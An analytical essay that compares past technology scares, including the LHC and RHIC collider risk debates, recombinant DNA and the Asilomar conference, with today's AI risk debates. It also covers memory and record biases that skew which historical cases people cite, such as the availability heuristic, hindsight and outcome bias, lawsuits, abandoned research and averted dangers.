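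Kent (2003), a physicist at Cambridge, pointed out in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that this conclusion was wrong. A limit of 1 in 50 million for ten years still allows a high chance of destroying the Earth at some point over 500 million years. Kent also multiplied the limit by the world's population of about six billion to get 120 expected deaths, and doubted that any government would approve an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people. Alvaro de Rujula, who led the CERN group, called this multiplication "absurd", but it is a standard way to compare a small chance of a huge loss with a certain smaller one.

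The Brookhaven reviewers made a worse mistake. Under their most cautious assumptions, the Moon's survival showed only that the chance of disaster was below about 1 in 10,000, yet they called this "a comfortable margin of error" in the first version of their report. After Kent objected, they withdrew the phrase and lowered the limit to 1 in 100,000, which still allows 60,000 expected deaths. In a note added in 2015, Kent guessed at what had confused them. If the collider had been almost certain to destroy the Earth, cosmic rays would have made at least 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and it would almost certainly have been destroyed. But if the collider's chance of disaster were 1 in 10,000, cosmic rays would have made only about one, and the Moon would have had a 37 percent chance of surviving.

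Kent thought it wrong to let the scientists a laboratory happened to consult decide how much risk was acceptable. He wanted general agreement on the limit well before any risky experiment, after a debate that included experts with no stake in the result. British rules for nuclear waste capped the risk of killing a handful of people at one in a million per year. Kent scaled this up to the world's population and got a maximum risk of about one in a million billion per year for destroying the Earth. He thought that counting future generations would justify a much lower figure. Some people at CERN and Brookhaven had discussed a looser test, under which any risk smaller than that of extinction by an asteroid would be acceptable. Kent replied that a factory that killed 10,000 people a year could not be excused on the grounds that far more die of natural causes.

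None of this means that the Brookhaven collider was dangerous. Kent stressed that the figures were upper limits, not estimates, and that the true risk was zero if current theory was right. His earlier paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (Kent, 2000), listed ways the limits could fail. For example, strangelets that lasted more than a millionth of a second but less than a million years could destroy the Earth, yet almost none of those made in space would last long enough for astronomers to see their effects. The paper also noted that these problems did not affect the theoretical case against dangerous strangelets. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) likewise cautions that flaws in the safety analyses do not imply a high risk.

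### When the argument itself may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this kind of worry into a formula. A safety report calculates the chance of disaster on the assumption that its own argument is sound. The overall chance must also allow for the possibility that the argument is flawed:

P(disaster) = P(disaster | argument sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | argument flawed) × P(flawed)

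The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and if it is, the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000. The first term of the sum is then about one in a billion and the second is one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

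The table gives this example in its first row. The other rows change one number at a time.

| Calculated risk if the argument is sound | Chance the argument is flawed | Chance of disaster if it is flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
| 1 in 10⁴⁰ | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a billion | About 1 in a billion |
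| 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 10 |

According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), physicists never published odds for a black hole disaster at the LHC, but Mangano mentioned a probability below 1 in 10⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford. The second row shows that such a tiny number hardly matters unless the chance that the argument behind it is wrong is almost as small.

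A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. The CERN group's strangelet calculation took about thirty steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 percent.

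They then applied the formula to the LHC. If people would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and the safety argument has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15 percent. They thought nobody had justified such a low figure, and concluded that the 2008 safety report should not be treated as final. They also answered the objection that this reasoning would forbid even dropping a pencil. Nobody knows of any way for a dropped pencil to destroy the world, so holding on to it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out.

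Jaffe, Busza and colleagues had already replied to worst-case reasoning of this sort in the revised Brookhaven report, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*. They wrote that no limit is possible if critics may assume "arbitrarily poor physics". They also observed that the assumptions needed to defeat the Moon argument would not make dangerous strangelets any more likely to form. In terms of the formula, they were saying that the chance of disaster stays extremely small even if part of the safety argument fails.

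This reply is even stronger for black holes at the LHC. A disaster would require extra dimensions of the right size, black holes that don't evaporate but do lose their charge, and an error in the calculations about white dwarfs. Ord and colleagues praised Giddings and Mangano for building their argument in layers, each a backup in case the one before it fails. Ord and colleagues were right that nobody had put a well-founded number on the remaining risk, but the layers are a good reason to think it is much smaller than their illustrative figures suggest.

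### What the case can show

The LHC has run since 2010 and has come close to its full design energy without doing any harm. This alone doesn't prove that it is safe, since a trapped black hole could take hundreds of thousands of years to grow. John Ellis, who co-wrote CERN's safety report, told colleagues in August 2008 that within weeks of the start they would know the report was right, and Johnson rightly objected that they would not. The theoretical arguments and the survival of the white dwarfs are better reasons for calling this a false alarm.

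The builders judged the danger negligible, published their reasons before the machine started, and went ahead. The alarm came mostly from outsiders, although Wilczek introduced the public to strangelets. The case is therefore no evidence of how often people proceed when they believe their own work is dangerous. Kent mentions an earlier episode that is closer to that situation. Before the first atomic bomb test, some physicists considered whether the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project, reportedly said years later that he would have stopped if the chance had been above three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the question, thought Compton had made the number up.

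Unlike the LHC's builders, several AI developers put the danger at 10 percent or more. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes the same contrast, noting that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". In the formula, the chance of a hidden mistake can greatly increase a risk of one in a billion, but with the numbers in the last row of the table, it barely changes a risk of one in ten.

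The LHC counts as one false alarm in judging how often feared dangers prove real. It also offers some mixed evidence on whether makers disclose what they know. CERN published its reasoning in enough detail for outsiders to attack it, but its claims of safety became bolder as they moved up the organization. Giddings and Mangano found no risk "of any significance", CERN's safety group found "no conceivable danger", and the committee that reviewed both documents said they excluded "any possibility" of danger from black holes. Brookhaven was slower to correct itself. In April 2003, more than two years after its reviewers had withdrawn their remark about a comfortable margin, Kent found that the laboratory's website still directed readers to the old version of their review.

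## The fear of recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is DNA made by joining pieces from different organisms. Unlike the LHC's builders, the biologists who made it were the first to worry about it, and they stopped some of their experiments in 1974 until they had agreed on precautions.

To join two pieces of DNA, a biologist cuts them with an enzyme that leaves matching ends. The ends stick together even if one piece comes from a frog and the other from a bacterium, and another enzyme seals the join. The biologist usually attaches the foreign gene to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy separately from their main chromosome, and puts the plasmid into a bacterium. Each time the bacterium divides, it copies the foreign gene along with its own, and by the next morning there may be billions of copies. Biologists can then study the gene or use the bacteria to make a protein such as insulin.

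The bacterium was nearly always *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*). According to Invention & Technology's *The DNA Dilemma*, so many biologists had worked on it that one could call it the best-understood species in the world, humans included. But strains of *E. coli* live in the human gut, and they can swap genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease. Suppose a researcher gave *E. coli* a gene from a tumor virus, or a gene for a toxin, and then accidentally swallowed some. This was easy to do when people still sucked liquids into pipettes by mouth. The bacteria might settle in the researcher's gut and carry the gene to other people.

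### From one postponed experiment to a moratorium

In December 1970 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University, began working toward putting DNA from a monkey virus called SV40 into *E. coli*, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*. SV40 caused tumors in hamsters. It had also contaminated some batches of polio vaccine, which manufacturers grew in monkey kidney cells, and many people who received the vaccine had antibodies to the virus.

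In June 1971 Mertz described the plan at a course in Cold Spring Harbor, New York, and her instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) quotes Pollack as later saying it would be "a real disaster" if one of the viruses in laboratories turned out to cause cancer in people. Berg was indignant, but he asked other scientists what they thought and then dropped the plan. In 1972 his group joined SV40 DNA to bacterial genes but didn't put the result into bacteria.

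Berg's method was slow and difficult. In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer found a much easier one, which Berg said "made it possible for anybody to do anything". Scientists began calling Berg to ask for materials. When he questioned them, he often found that they had not considered the dangers of what they were planning, according to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025).

Boyer described the new method that year at the Gordon Research Conference on Nucleic Acids. The scientists there voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the risks, and the meeting's two chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, published the request as an open letter. The academy appointed a committee led by Berg that included Cohen, Boyer and James Watson, a co-discoverer of the structure of DNA.

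In July 1974 the committee replied in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), asking scientists throughout the world to put off two types of experiment. One was giving bacteria new kinds of antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins. The other was joining DNA from tumor viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that can copy itself. The committee asked only for careful thought before anyone put other animal DNA into bacteria. It acknowledged that its concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that waiting would delay or possibly end worthwhile research.

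No law required scientists to observe the moratorium, and many protested it, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* states that everyone observed it.

### The Asilomar rules

About 150 people, mostly molecular biologists, met from February 24 to 27, 1975, at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast, to decide whether to end the pause. They argued for three days without agreeing on much. On the last evening several lawyers spoke, and one explained what might happen to scientists and their universities if someone got hurt. The organizers stayed up that night writing recommendations. They had hoped to avoid a vote, but the participants insisted on one and approved the recommendations overwhelmingly. Watson, Cohen and Joshua Lederberg, another prominent geneticist, voted against them, according to *The Asilomar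 Conference* (Grace, 2015).

The scientists agreed that most of the research should go ahead, with precautions that matched the estimated risk. The table lists the main categories from the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*.

| Estimated risk | Example | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Lab coats; no eating or smoking |
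| Low | DNA from cold-blooded animals | No pipetting by mouth; cabinets to contain airborne droplets |
| Moderate | DNA from animal viruses or warm-blooded animals | Gloves; lower air pressure inside the room; weakened bacteria |
| High | Genes that might make a bacterium much more dangerous | Air locks, showers and treatment of all waste |
| Too serious to attempt yet | DNA from highly dangerous microbes; toxin genes | Not to be done |

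The participants expected to revise these categories. They wrote that many of the dangers might prove "less serious and/or less probable than we now suspect".

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most American biology research, issued its first full guidelines on June 23, 1976, and made them a condition of funding. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, much like those in the table. P1 required little more than good laboratory habits, while P4 required a sealed facility where people handled microbes through the gloves of a closed cabinet. They also set levels of biological containment, which meant using bacteria too weak to survive for long outside the laboratory.

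By then the public had become involved. Harvard wanted to build a containment laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, suggested that its scientists might create an incurable disease or a monster. Some biologists opposed it too. In The Harvard Crimson's *Should Recombinant DNA Work End* (1976), a Harvard biologist pointed out that every level of containment required insect control, and that the building where the biologist worked was full of ants nobody could get rid of.

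The Cambridge city council held a hearing that lasted until one in the morning, and two weeks later it voted for a three-month halt. It set up a review board of residents, including a nun and an engineer, who listened to more than 100 hours of testimony. On their advice, the city passed the first city law on recombinant DNA, which essentially turned the NIH guidelines into local rules. Other cities debated restrictions, and by 1978 members of Congress had introduced 16 bills.

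### Testing the fear

An epidemic would have required a dangerous gene to get into a bacterium, the bacterium to escape the laboratory and then survive and multiply outside it, and the gene to work well enough to cause disease. The chance of an epidemic is the product of the chances of these steps, each given that the earlier ones have happened. If there were four steps with a chance of 1 in 100 each, the chance of all four would be 1 in 100 million.

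Researchers soon found reasons to think that some of these steps were unlikely. In June 1977, a group of 45 specialists in infectious disease and microbiology reviewed the evidence on K-12, the strain of *E. coli* that most laboratories used. They concluded that K-12 does not thrive in the human gut, and that researchers had failed to make it harmful even by adding genes known to help bacteria cause disease. Biologists also discovered that animal and plant genes are structured differently from bacterial ones, so a bacterium that picked one up by accident would be unlikely to make anything from it.

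A more direct test used polyoma, a mouse virus that causes tumors in hamsters. NIH scientists put polyoma DNA into *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to animals. None of the animals developed tumors, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *The Question of Risk*, part of a 1981 report to Congress. The scientists had chosen polyoma as a worst case because no known tumor virus was more infectious to hamsters. If polyoma was harmless inside *E. coli*, other tumor viruses probably would be too.

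To interpret this result, the scientists also needed to know how infectious polyoma DNA was by itself. Israel, Chan and colleagues (1979), in *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters*, found that the bare DNA was 10,000 to 100,000 times less effective than the whole virus at starting an infection when injected into mice. Even so, injecting 0.0001 to 0.001 micrograms of DNA was typically enough to infect a mouse. Mice that ate microgram amounts, at least a thousand times as much, did not become infected.

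The feeding result is reassuring about spilled DNA, but less so about bacteria, which might protect the DNA from digestion and keep making more of it, so the scientists had to test the bacteria too. That test was probably less sensitive than the Office of Technology Assessment implied when it wrote that an injection of "just a few molecules" of viral DNA was known to cause tumors. Polyoma DNA is about 5,300 base pairs long, so even 0.0001 micrograms contains nearly 20 million molecules. The mouse study measured infection rather than tumors, but the gap between a few molecules and nearly 20 million is still very large.

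The experiments also couldn't show that every other virus would be harmless in *E. coli*, or that polyoma would be harmless in other bacteria. Some scientists suspected that polyoma might be a special case, and someone at a meeting of the NIH's advisory committee suggested testing several more viruses. The Office of Technology Assessment asked how many would be enough, and concluded that that depended on how a person saw the risk.

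The historian Susan Wright made the more serious criticism that scientists had designed the risk tests partly for political effect. Grist quotes the transcript of a planning meeting at which one participant said that using known pathogens made more sense scientifically but would take them in the wrong direction politically. Another said, "It's molecular politics, not molecular biology". These remarks are good evidence that politics influenced the choice of tests.

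Grist also reports that the weakened bacteria gave some animals tumors and that the scientists played this down. The Office of Technology Assessment, however, reports no tumors from the bacteria, but adds in a footnote that some combinations of plasmid and tumor virus DNA caused infections when they were not inside bacteria. Even if that footnote describes the result Wright had in mind, most readers of the report would have missed it.

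Another fear was that bacteria carrying the gene for human insulin might colonize people and upset their hormones. Scientists at a 1980 workshop calculated the worst case. They assumed that the engineered bacteria had replaced all the *E. coli* in a person's gut and devoted 30 percent of their protein production to the raw form of insulin, and that the person absorbed all of it. This would add about 0.6 units of insulin a day to the 25 to 30 that a healthy body makes. But a similar calculation for interferon, a protein that some doctors were trying against cancer, gave about 70 micrograms, the largest daily dose then in use, and nobody knew what that would do to a person over many years.

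The best evidence about the original fear came from relaxing the rules. The NIH substantially cut its containment requirements in 1978 and 1980. By 1981, about 85 percent of permitted experiments needed only the lowest levels of containment, and about 97 percent needed no federal registration or review. If strict containment had been preventing serious harm, that harm should have started to appear once laboratories relaxed it. The Office of Technology Assessment found no demonstrable harm up to 1981, and Grace reports wide agreement in 2015 that the research had proved fairly safe. The weakened bacteria also proved hardier than their designers had believed, so even the early precautions were not as strong as they seemed.

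The main fear was therefore more a false alarm than an averted danger. The fear of the experiments that remained off limits can't be called a false alarm. In 1981 there was still agreement that nobody should put genes for known toxins into bacteria, because the danger was real. Nothing went wrong with those experiments, but that may be because people didn't do them.

### Was the caution worth it?

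Watson signed the 1974 letter and soon regretted it. He later called the moratorium "a silly emotional response" and compared the affair to the rush to build fallout shelters in the early 1960s. Cohen and Boyer also criticized how their colleagues handled it. Even Berg had doubts at the time. In 1977 he told a senator that the experience had become "nightmarish and disastrous", and when a television interviewer asked whether he had regrets, he declined to answer.

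David Baltimore, another signer, thought that things would have been much worse if the signers had not spoken up. Berg came to agree, and said that scientists had won public trust by raising the problem themselves. They also got guidelines that the NIH could quickly relax, whereas Congress might have passed a law that was harder to change. Laboratories also became safer, because many chemists and other newcomers had moved into the field without learning how to handle microbes, and the new rules forced them to learn.

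The moratorium disrupted research little, since it delayed a limited set of experiments for seven months. Watson and Berg complained mostly about the years of hearings and proposed laws that followed. The letter helped to bring these about, but the public might have been angrier if a journalist had discovered the scientists' worries first. Berg's claim about trust is plausible, but he was not a neutral judge of it.

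Grace points out that the biologists who urged caution did not necessarily think disaster was more likely than not. Precautions against a small chance of an epidemic can be sensible even if no epidemic occurs. Scientists still disagree about whether their predecessors should have known better in 1975.

Others have feared that people would use genetic engineering to cause harm deliberately. The organizers of Asilomar kept biological weapons off the agenda, and Grace calls intentional hazards "a different story". In 1981 the Office of Technology Assessment played down this danger, partly on the grounds that dozens of countries had ratified a treaty against biological weapons and one must assume they had signed in good faith. The Soviet Union had ratified the treaty but was secretly running an enormous biological weapons program that used genetic engineering. Baltimore nevertheless told Grace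 that natural organisms still made more promising weapons than artificial ones.

Researchers have also made a virus deadlier by accident. In 2001 an Australian team reported that it had added a mouse gene to the mousepox virus while trying to make mice infertile. The altered virus killed mice from a strain that normally resists mousepox, including some vaccinated ones. It did not threaten people, but it showed that adding a single gene can make a pathogen deadlier. The false alarm was about weakened *E. coli* carrying assorted foreign genes, and the claim that genetic engineering is harmless is much broader than that case can prove.

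### Where the case belongs

Recombinant DNA is unlike tobacco, leaded gasoline or the LHC in terms of belief, conduct and outcome. The biologists thought the danger was possible, paused some of the work, and then proceeded with precautions. The Asilomar statement says that few participants, if any, believed the methods were free of risk. Mertz said she didn't want to be the person who "created a monster that killed a million people". But neither the 1974 letter nor the Asilomar statement estimated the probability of a disaster, so it is hard to say whether these scientists were as worried as some heads of AI companies are.

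Someone calculating how often people proceed with work they believe is dangerous could count this case either way, depending on the date and the type of experiment. In the fall of 1974 the biologists had stopped the experiments that worried them most. Two years later they were doing many of those experiments under the NIH's rules, though some remained prohibited. Berg's decision in 1971 is easier to classify, because he gave up a particular experiment after a colleague objected.

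The biologists' beliefs about danger also depended on whose experiments they were judging. Berg, Watson and Singer noticed that scientists tended to think their own work was safe but were less sure about everyone else's. Pollack said he would probably have explained away his worries if his own research had been at stake. Science for the People's *Dealing With Experts* argued that scientists who would gain publications and jobs from a discovery could have different interests from most working people. This is a reason to give more weight to the biologists' warnings, which went against their interests, than to their later reassurances, though the record of the research after the rules were relaxed matters more than either.

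### Asilomar in debates about AI

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangers from powerful technologies, held a conference on AI at the same site. The conference produced the 23 Asilomar AI Principles. Under these principles, developers should cooperate so that nobody cuts corners on safety, and efforts against catastrophic risks should be in proportion to their expected impact. The biologists had also wanted precautions to match the estimated risk, but they had specified the precautions in detail, including the use of gloves. The AI principles are much more general and include no call for a pause.

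Grace wrote her study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that works on AI safety. To find out whether an effort to prevent harm from AI was unusually ambitious, she looked for an earlier effort with similar difficulties. She found several similarities, including a fairly new kind of danger and few chances to learn from mistakes. But the biologists were dealing with experiments they could already do rather than something fifteen or more years away, and many leading scientists in the field supported them. When she wrote, AI researchers rarely led the work on AI risk. That contrast is now out of date, since the heads of several AI companies talk openly about catastrophe.

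Grace acknowledged that the biologists' fears had been mistaken. She called the dangers "close to non-existent" but still thought that people could learn from the scientists' response, for example that social pressure could enforce a moratorium. AI developers ignored the moratorium proposed in 2023. The astronomer Martin Rees had told Grace that a voluntary agreement like Asilomar's would be harder to reach today, partly because competition and commercial pressure are stronger. The biologists belonged to a small field, and most depended on the same source of money.

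The historian Luis Campos, who organized a fiftieth-anniversary meeting at Asilomar in February 2025, told Distillations that AI, like recombinant DNA, is powerful and potentially hazardous. He said people should try to recover the feeling of a time when experts disagreed and kept changing their minds. The meeting covered AI mainly for what it might do in biology, alongside research on pathogens and attempts to build artificial cells.

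The 2017 principles and Campos both treat Asilomar as an example of how to act under uncertainty, but only Grace says much about whether the danger was real. Sceptics of AI risk could make more use of the case, because leading experts warned about their own work and turned out to be wrong. The sceptics would also have to explain how those experts learned of their mistake. The biologists could feed bacteria to mice and relax their rules gradually, whereas a mistake about the most dangerous AI systems might leave no one able to try again.

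## Why some past cases are never available to cite

Paul Berg's decision to drop his tumor virus experiment in 1971 is well known partly because he later won a Nobel Prize and the worry about recombinant DNA grew into a public controversy. If an obscure biologist had quietly given up a frightening experiment, historians would probably never have heard of it. Before anyone can cite a past case in a debate about AI, somebody must have recorded it, the record must have lasted, and people must still remember it. Some kinds of case are more likely than others to meet these conditions, so the available examples are skewed before anyone chooses among them.

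### Memory

People often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, a shortcut that psychologists call the availability heuristic. In 1973 Tversky and Kahneman tested it by playing people recorded lists of 39 names. Each list had 19 very famous people of one sex and 20 less famous people of the other. Some listeners wrote down the names they remembered, averaging 12.3 of the famous names and 8.4 of the others. Another 99 listeners judged whether their list had more men or more women, and 80 of them wrongly chose the sex with the famous names.

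Listeners were about one and a half times as likely to remember a famous name as a less famous one. A disaster that killed many people is usually more famous than a warning that came to nothing, so a writer who tries to recall comparisons with AI will tend to think of disasters, and may then conclude that disasters are the usual outcome. There are exceptions, such as the Large Hadron Collider, which became famous without harming anyone.

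Researchers have confirmed the heuristic in at least one other task. FORRT's *Availability*, an entry in a database of repeated experiments, lists a 2016 study in which about 2,900 people judged where certain letters appear in words. Like the participants in the original experiment, they tended to think that the letters come first more often than third. But easily remembered examples don't always mislead people. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, reanalyzed a 1978 American study along with later data from Germany and Switzerland. In all three countries the media gave far too much attention to dramatic causes of death, such as murder and tornadoes, but people's estimates were distorted in the same way only in the American data. Pachur suggests that people rely more on deaths among those they know than on the news. Personal contacts are little help in judging past technologies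 such as leaded gasoline, because hardly anyone knows someone who worked on them.

Two other biases affect the cases that people do remember. Hindsight bias is the tendency, once people know a result, to overestimate how predictable it was. In a 1975 experiment, reprinted in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), students in Israel read a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Twenty students who did not know the result gave a British victory an average chance of 33.8 percent. Twenty others, whose account added that the British had won, gave it 57.2 percent. Other groups read false endings and became more confident in those. In all 24 comparisons of this kind, which covered four events, people who had read an ending thought it likelier than people who had not, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

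The ending students believed also affected which facts they thought mattered. The account mentioned that British officers had learned caution only after serious setbacks. Students who thought the British had won rated this much more relevant than students who thought the Gurkhas had. In a second experiment, students who knew an ending tried to answer as if they didn't, but overestimated how much they would have foreseen.

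For this second experiment, FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists one successful replication, with 890 participants, and two failures. One of the failures, Seda and colleagues' *Hindsight Bias* (2025), tested 431 Brazilians and found an overall effect of 0.12 standard deviations, compared with 0.60 in the successful replication. The bias may therefore be much weaker than the 1975 figures suggest.

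If hindsight bias affects how people read history, it would make true warnings look obvious and false alarms look silly, so telling them apart would seem easier than it was. It would also encourage people to assume that the makers of a harmful product must have known it was harmful. But what the makers of leaded gasoline believed about exhaust fumes is disputed.

The other bias is outcome bias, which is judging a decision by its result even when the result is no evidence of whether the decision was wise. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate 15 medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician went ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70. The operation killed 8 percent of patients. The students knew these odds in both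 versions of the case, but they rated the decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated this case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one ending. The physician's decision scored 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death. Even the 44 people who said one should ignore the outcome rated successful decisions higher.

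The 8 percent risk in that story is close to the low end of Dario Amodei's range for the chance of an AI catastrophe. A gamble with a 10 percent chance of disaster turns out well nine times in ten, whether or not it was reckless. So if AI turns out well, that won't prove its developers were right to proceed, though many people will probably conclude that it does. Likewise, a past project that did no harm can look like a sensible decision when it was only a lucky one.

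### Lawsuits and private papers

The best evidence of what a company privately believed often comes from a lawsuit. American tobacco companies kept most of their internal papers private for decades. In 1994 someone anonymously sent about 4,000 pages from Brown & Williamson to Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco. Around the same time, the state of Minnesota and a health insurer sued the industry, and their lawyers obtained more than 30 million pages. Settlements in 1998 required the companies to make these papers public. The university's library now has an online archive of more than 14 million tobacco industry documents, where historians can read what company chemists such as Claude Teague wrote in the 1950s.

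Lawsuits that force companies to release internal files usually follow harm. Suppose a chemist at a food company wrote a memo in 1953 warning that a new sweetener was dangerous, the company sold it anyway, and it proved harmless. With no sick customers, no lawyers would have demanded the files, and the memo would probably have been shredded. The company would have believed in a danger and concealed it, just as the tobacco companies did, but nobody would be able to cite its case.

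People who judge AI developers by past cases tend to overestimate how reliable private fears are, because such fears come to light mainly after a disaster. They also tend to overestimate how harmful concealment is, because the secrets that turned out not to matter have stayed secret. It is harder to say whether they overestimate how common concealment is. Lawyers search for incriminating papers and ignore the rest, which makes it look more common, but many guilty companies have never had to disclose their files, which makes it look less common.

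Scientists leave better records than companies because they publish, so historians know a lot about the biologists who feared recombinant DNA, even though no epidemic followed. A dispute about money can also expose private papers without a catastrophe. Elon Musk sued OpenAI in 2024 over its move away from its nonprofit origins, and the dispute led to the release of emails in which the founders had discussed the dangers of AI and who should control it.

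### Abandoned work

People who stop because they fear their own work produce no disaster and usually no product, so historians have little to write about. This makes it look as though people almost always proceed.

Research on mirror bacteria is a recent exception, because the scientists announced why they were stopping. Many biological molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, like gloves, but life on Earth uses only one form of each. Every known organism builds its proteins from left-handed building blocks and has right-handed DNA. Chemists can already make some of these molecules in the reversed form, and a mirror bacterium would be made entirely of them. Immune systems recognize microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to notice a mirror bacterium. The viruses that attack ordinary bacteria probably couldn't infect it.

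In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal Science that mirror bacteria could cause deadly infections in people, animals and plants, and that nobody should make them unless strong evidence showed they would be safe. The scientists thought making one was at least ten years away. Kate Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota and one of the 38, had been working toward a mirror cell but gave it up after studying the risks.

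Adamala believed her own work might be dangerous and stopped, which is very close to what critics want from AI developers. But if everyone follows the advice not to make mirror bacteria, nobody will ever find out whether they would have spread. In fifty years people may well have forgotten the case, and anyone who counts only finished technologies will leave it out.

Katja Grace, who also wrote the study of Asilomar, argued in a 2022 essay that people turn down valuable technologies more often than is commonly thought. Her examples include human cloning, genetic changes to human embryos, and geoengineering, or deliberately altering the climate. One of the best-known geoengineering projects was a plan by Harvard researchers to release a small amount of reflective dust high in the atmosphere and study how it behaved. They called off a test flight in Sweden in 2021 after objections from environmentalists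 and the Saami, an indigenous people there. Harvard ended the project in 2024 without releasing anything.

These cases show that people sometimes stop, but many don't exactly fit the question about AI developers. The Harvard researchers did not think that a little dust was dangerous, and the objections came mostly from other people. Many people oppose human cloning because they think it is wrong, whether or not it is safe. Anyone who wants to know how often people stop *because they fear their own work* has to read the reasons in each case, and for abandoned work the reasons are often missing.

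The harm done by stopping is also easy to overlook, because nobody can identify the people who might otherwise have been saved. Grace mentions that American regulators blocked human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s until the 2000s, while the infection killed about half a million people a year worldwide.

### Dangers that people averted

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, were drifting into the upper atmosphere and would destroy ozone there. Ozone blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer. In 1985 British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. Two years later governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to limit CFCs, and countries have since phased out about 99 percent of the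 chemicals it covers. Scientists expect the ozone layer to recover by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. In a 2009 simulation of a world without the treaty, two-thirds of the ozone was gone by 2065.

Ozone depletion is clearly an averted danger, because scientists measured the damage before governments acted and then watched it level off. But someone who remembers the frightening headlines of the 1980s and has heard nothing about ozone since could easily mistake it for a false alarm.

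The year 2000 computer bug is much harder to classify. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so they would treat 2000 as 1900. Companies and governments spent an estimated $300 billion or more on repairs. On January 1, 2000, very little went wrong, and people have argued ever since about whether the repairs were the reason.

Italy and Russia prepared much less thoroughly for the year 2000 computer bug than the United States and Britain, yet they had few serious failures. The Australian economist John Quiggin argued that many organizations could have waited and fixed their computers as problems appeared. But the countries that prepared less also depended less on computers, and they benefited from software that foreign suppliers had already corrected. Some of the bugs that programmers missed did harm. A hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the risk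 of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women.

The warning that important programs would make mistakes was true, and programmers prevented many of those mistakes. The more dramatic warning that power grids and banks would collapse was probably exaggerated, since nothing like that happened even where people had done little to prepare.

Mistaking averted dangers for false alarms makes warnings look less reliable than they are. The opposite mistake is also possible, because people who gave a false warning can always say that it prevented the harm. Anyone who makes that claim should be able to point to damage that had already begun, as with ozone, or to places that ignored the warning and suffered.

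### Slow or redefined harm

Some harms take so long to appear that people dismiss warnings about them in the meantime. Yandell Henderson warned about lead in exhaust fumes in 1925, and a 1935 survey of false alarms might well have included his warning.

*The Doomers Were Right*, an essay published online in 2025, argues that many predictions people now laugh at were at least partly correct. The well-known case of the English weavers supports this. They feared that machines would take away their living, and they were right about what would happen to them. Britain had about 240,000 handloom weavers around 1820 and fewer than 50,000 by 1850, and the wages of those who remained had collapsed. Their descendants were much richer, which is why people now tell the story as a joke about fear of progress.

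In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells a story in which a king says that writing will make people forgetful because they will stop using their memories. Few people today can recite long poems, so the prediction probably came true. But people no longer mind, and most readers would say that books were worth the loss.

Charles II's fear of sedition in coffeehouses is a harder example. In July 1789 the journalist Camille Desmoulins urged a crowd outside a Paris café to take up arms, and two days later another crowd stormed the Bastille. A king would have felt vindicated, while a republican would have welcomed the outcome. But the French had other reasons to revolt, and Desmoulins could have given his speech outside a tavern. The fact that a feared event happened doesn't justify the fear if the thing people blamed did little to cause it.

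The weakest example is Dungeons & Dragons, a fantasy game that some American Christians in the 1980s thought would lead children to Satanism. Millions of people played it, but Satanism remained a tiny religion. The game may have made demons and magic seem more ordinary, but that is a much milder effect than the one those Christians feared.

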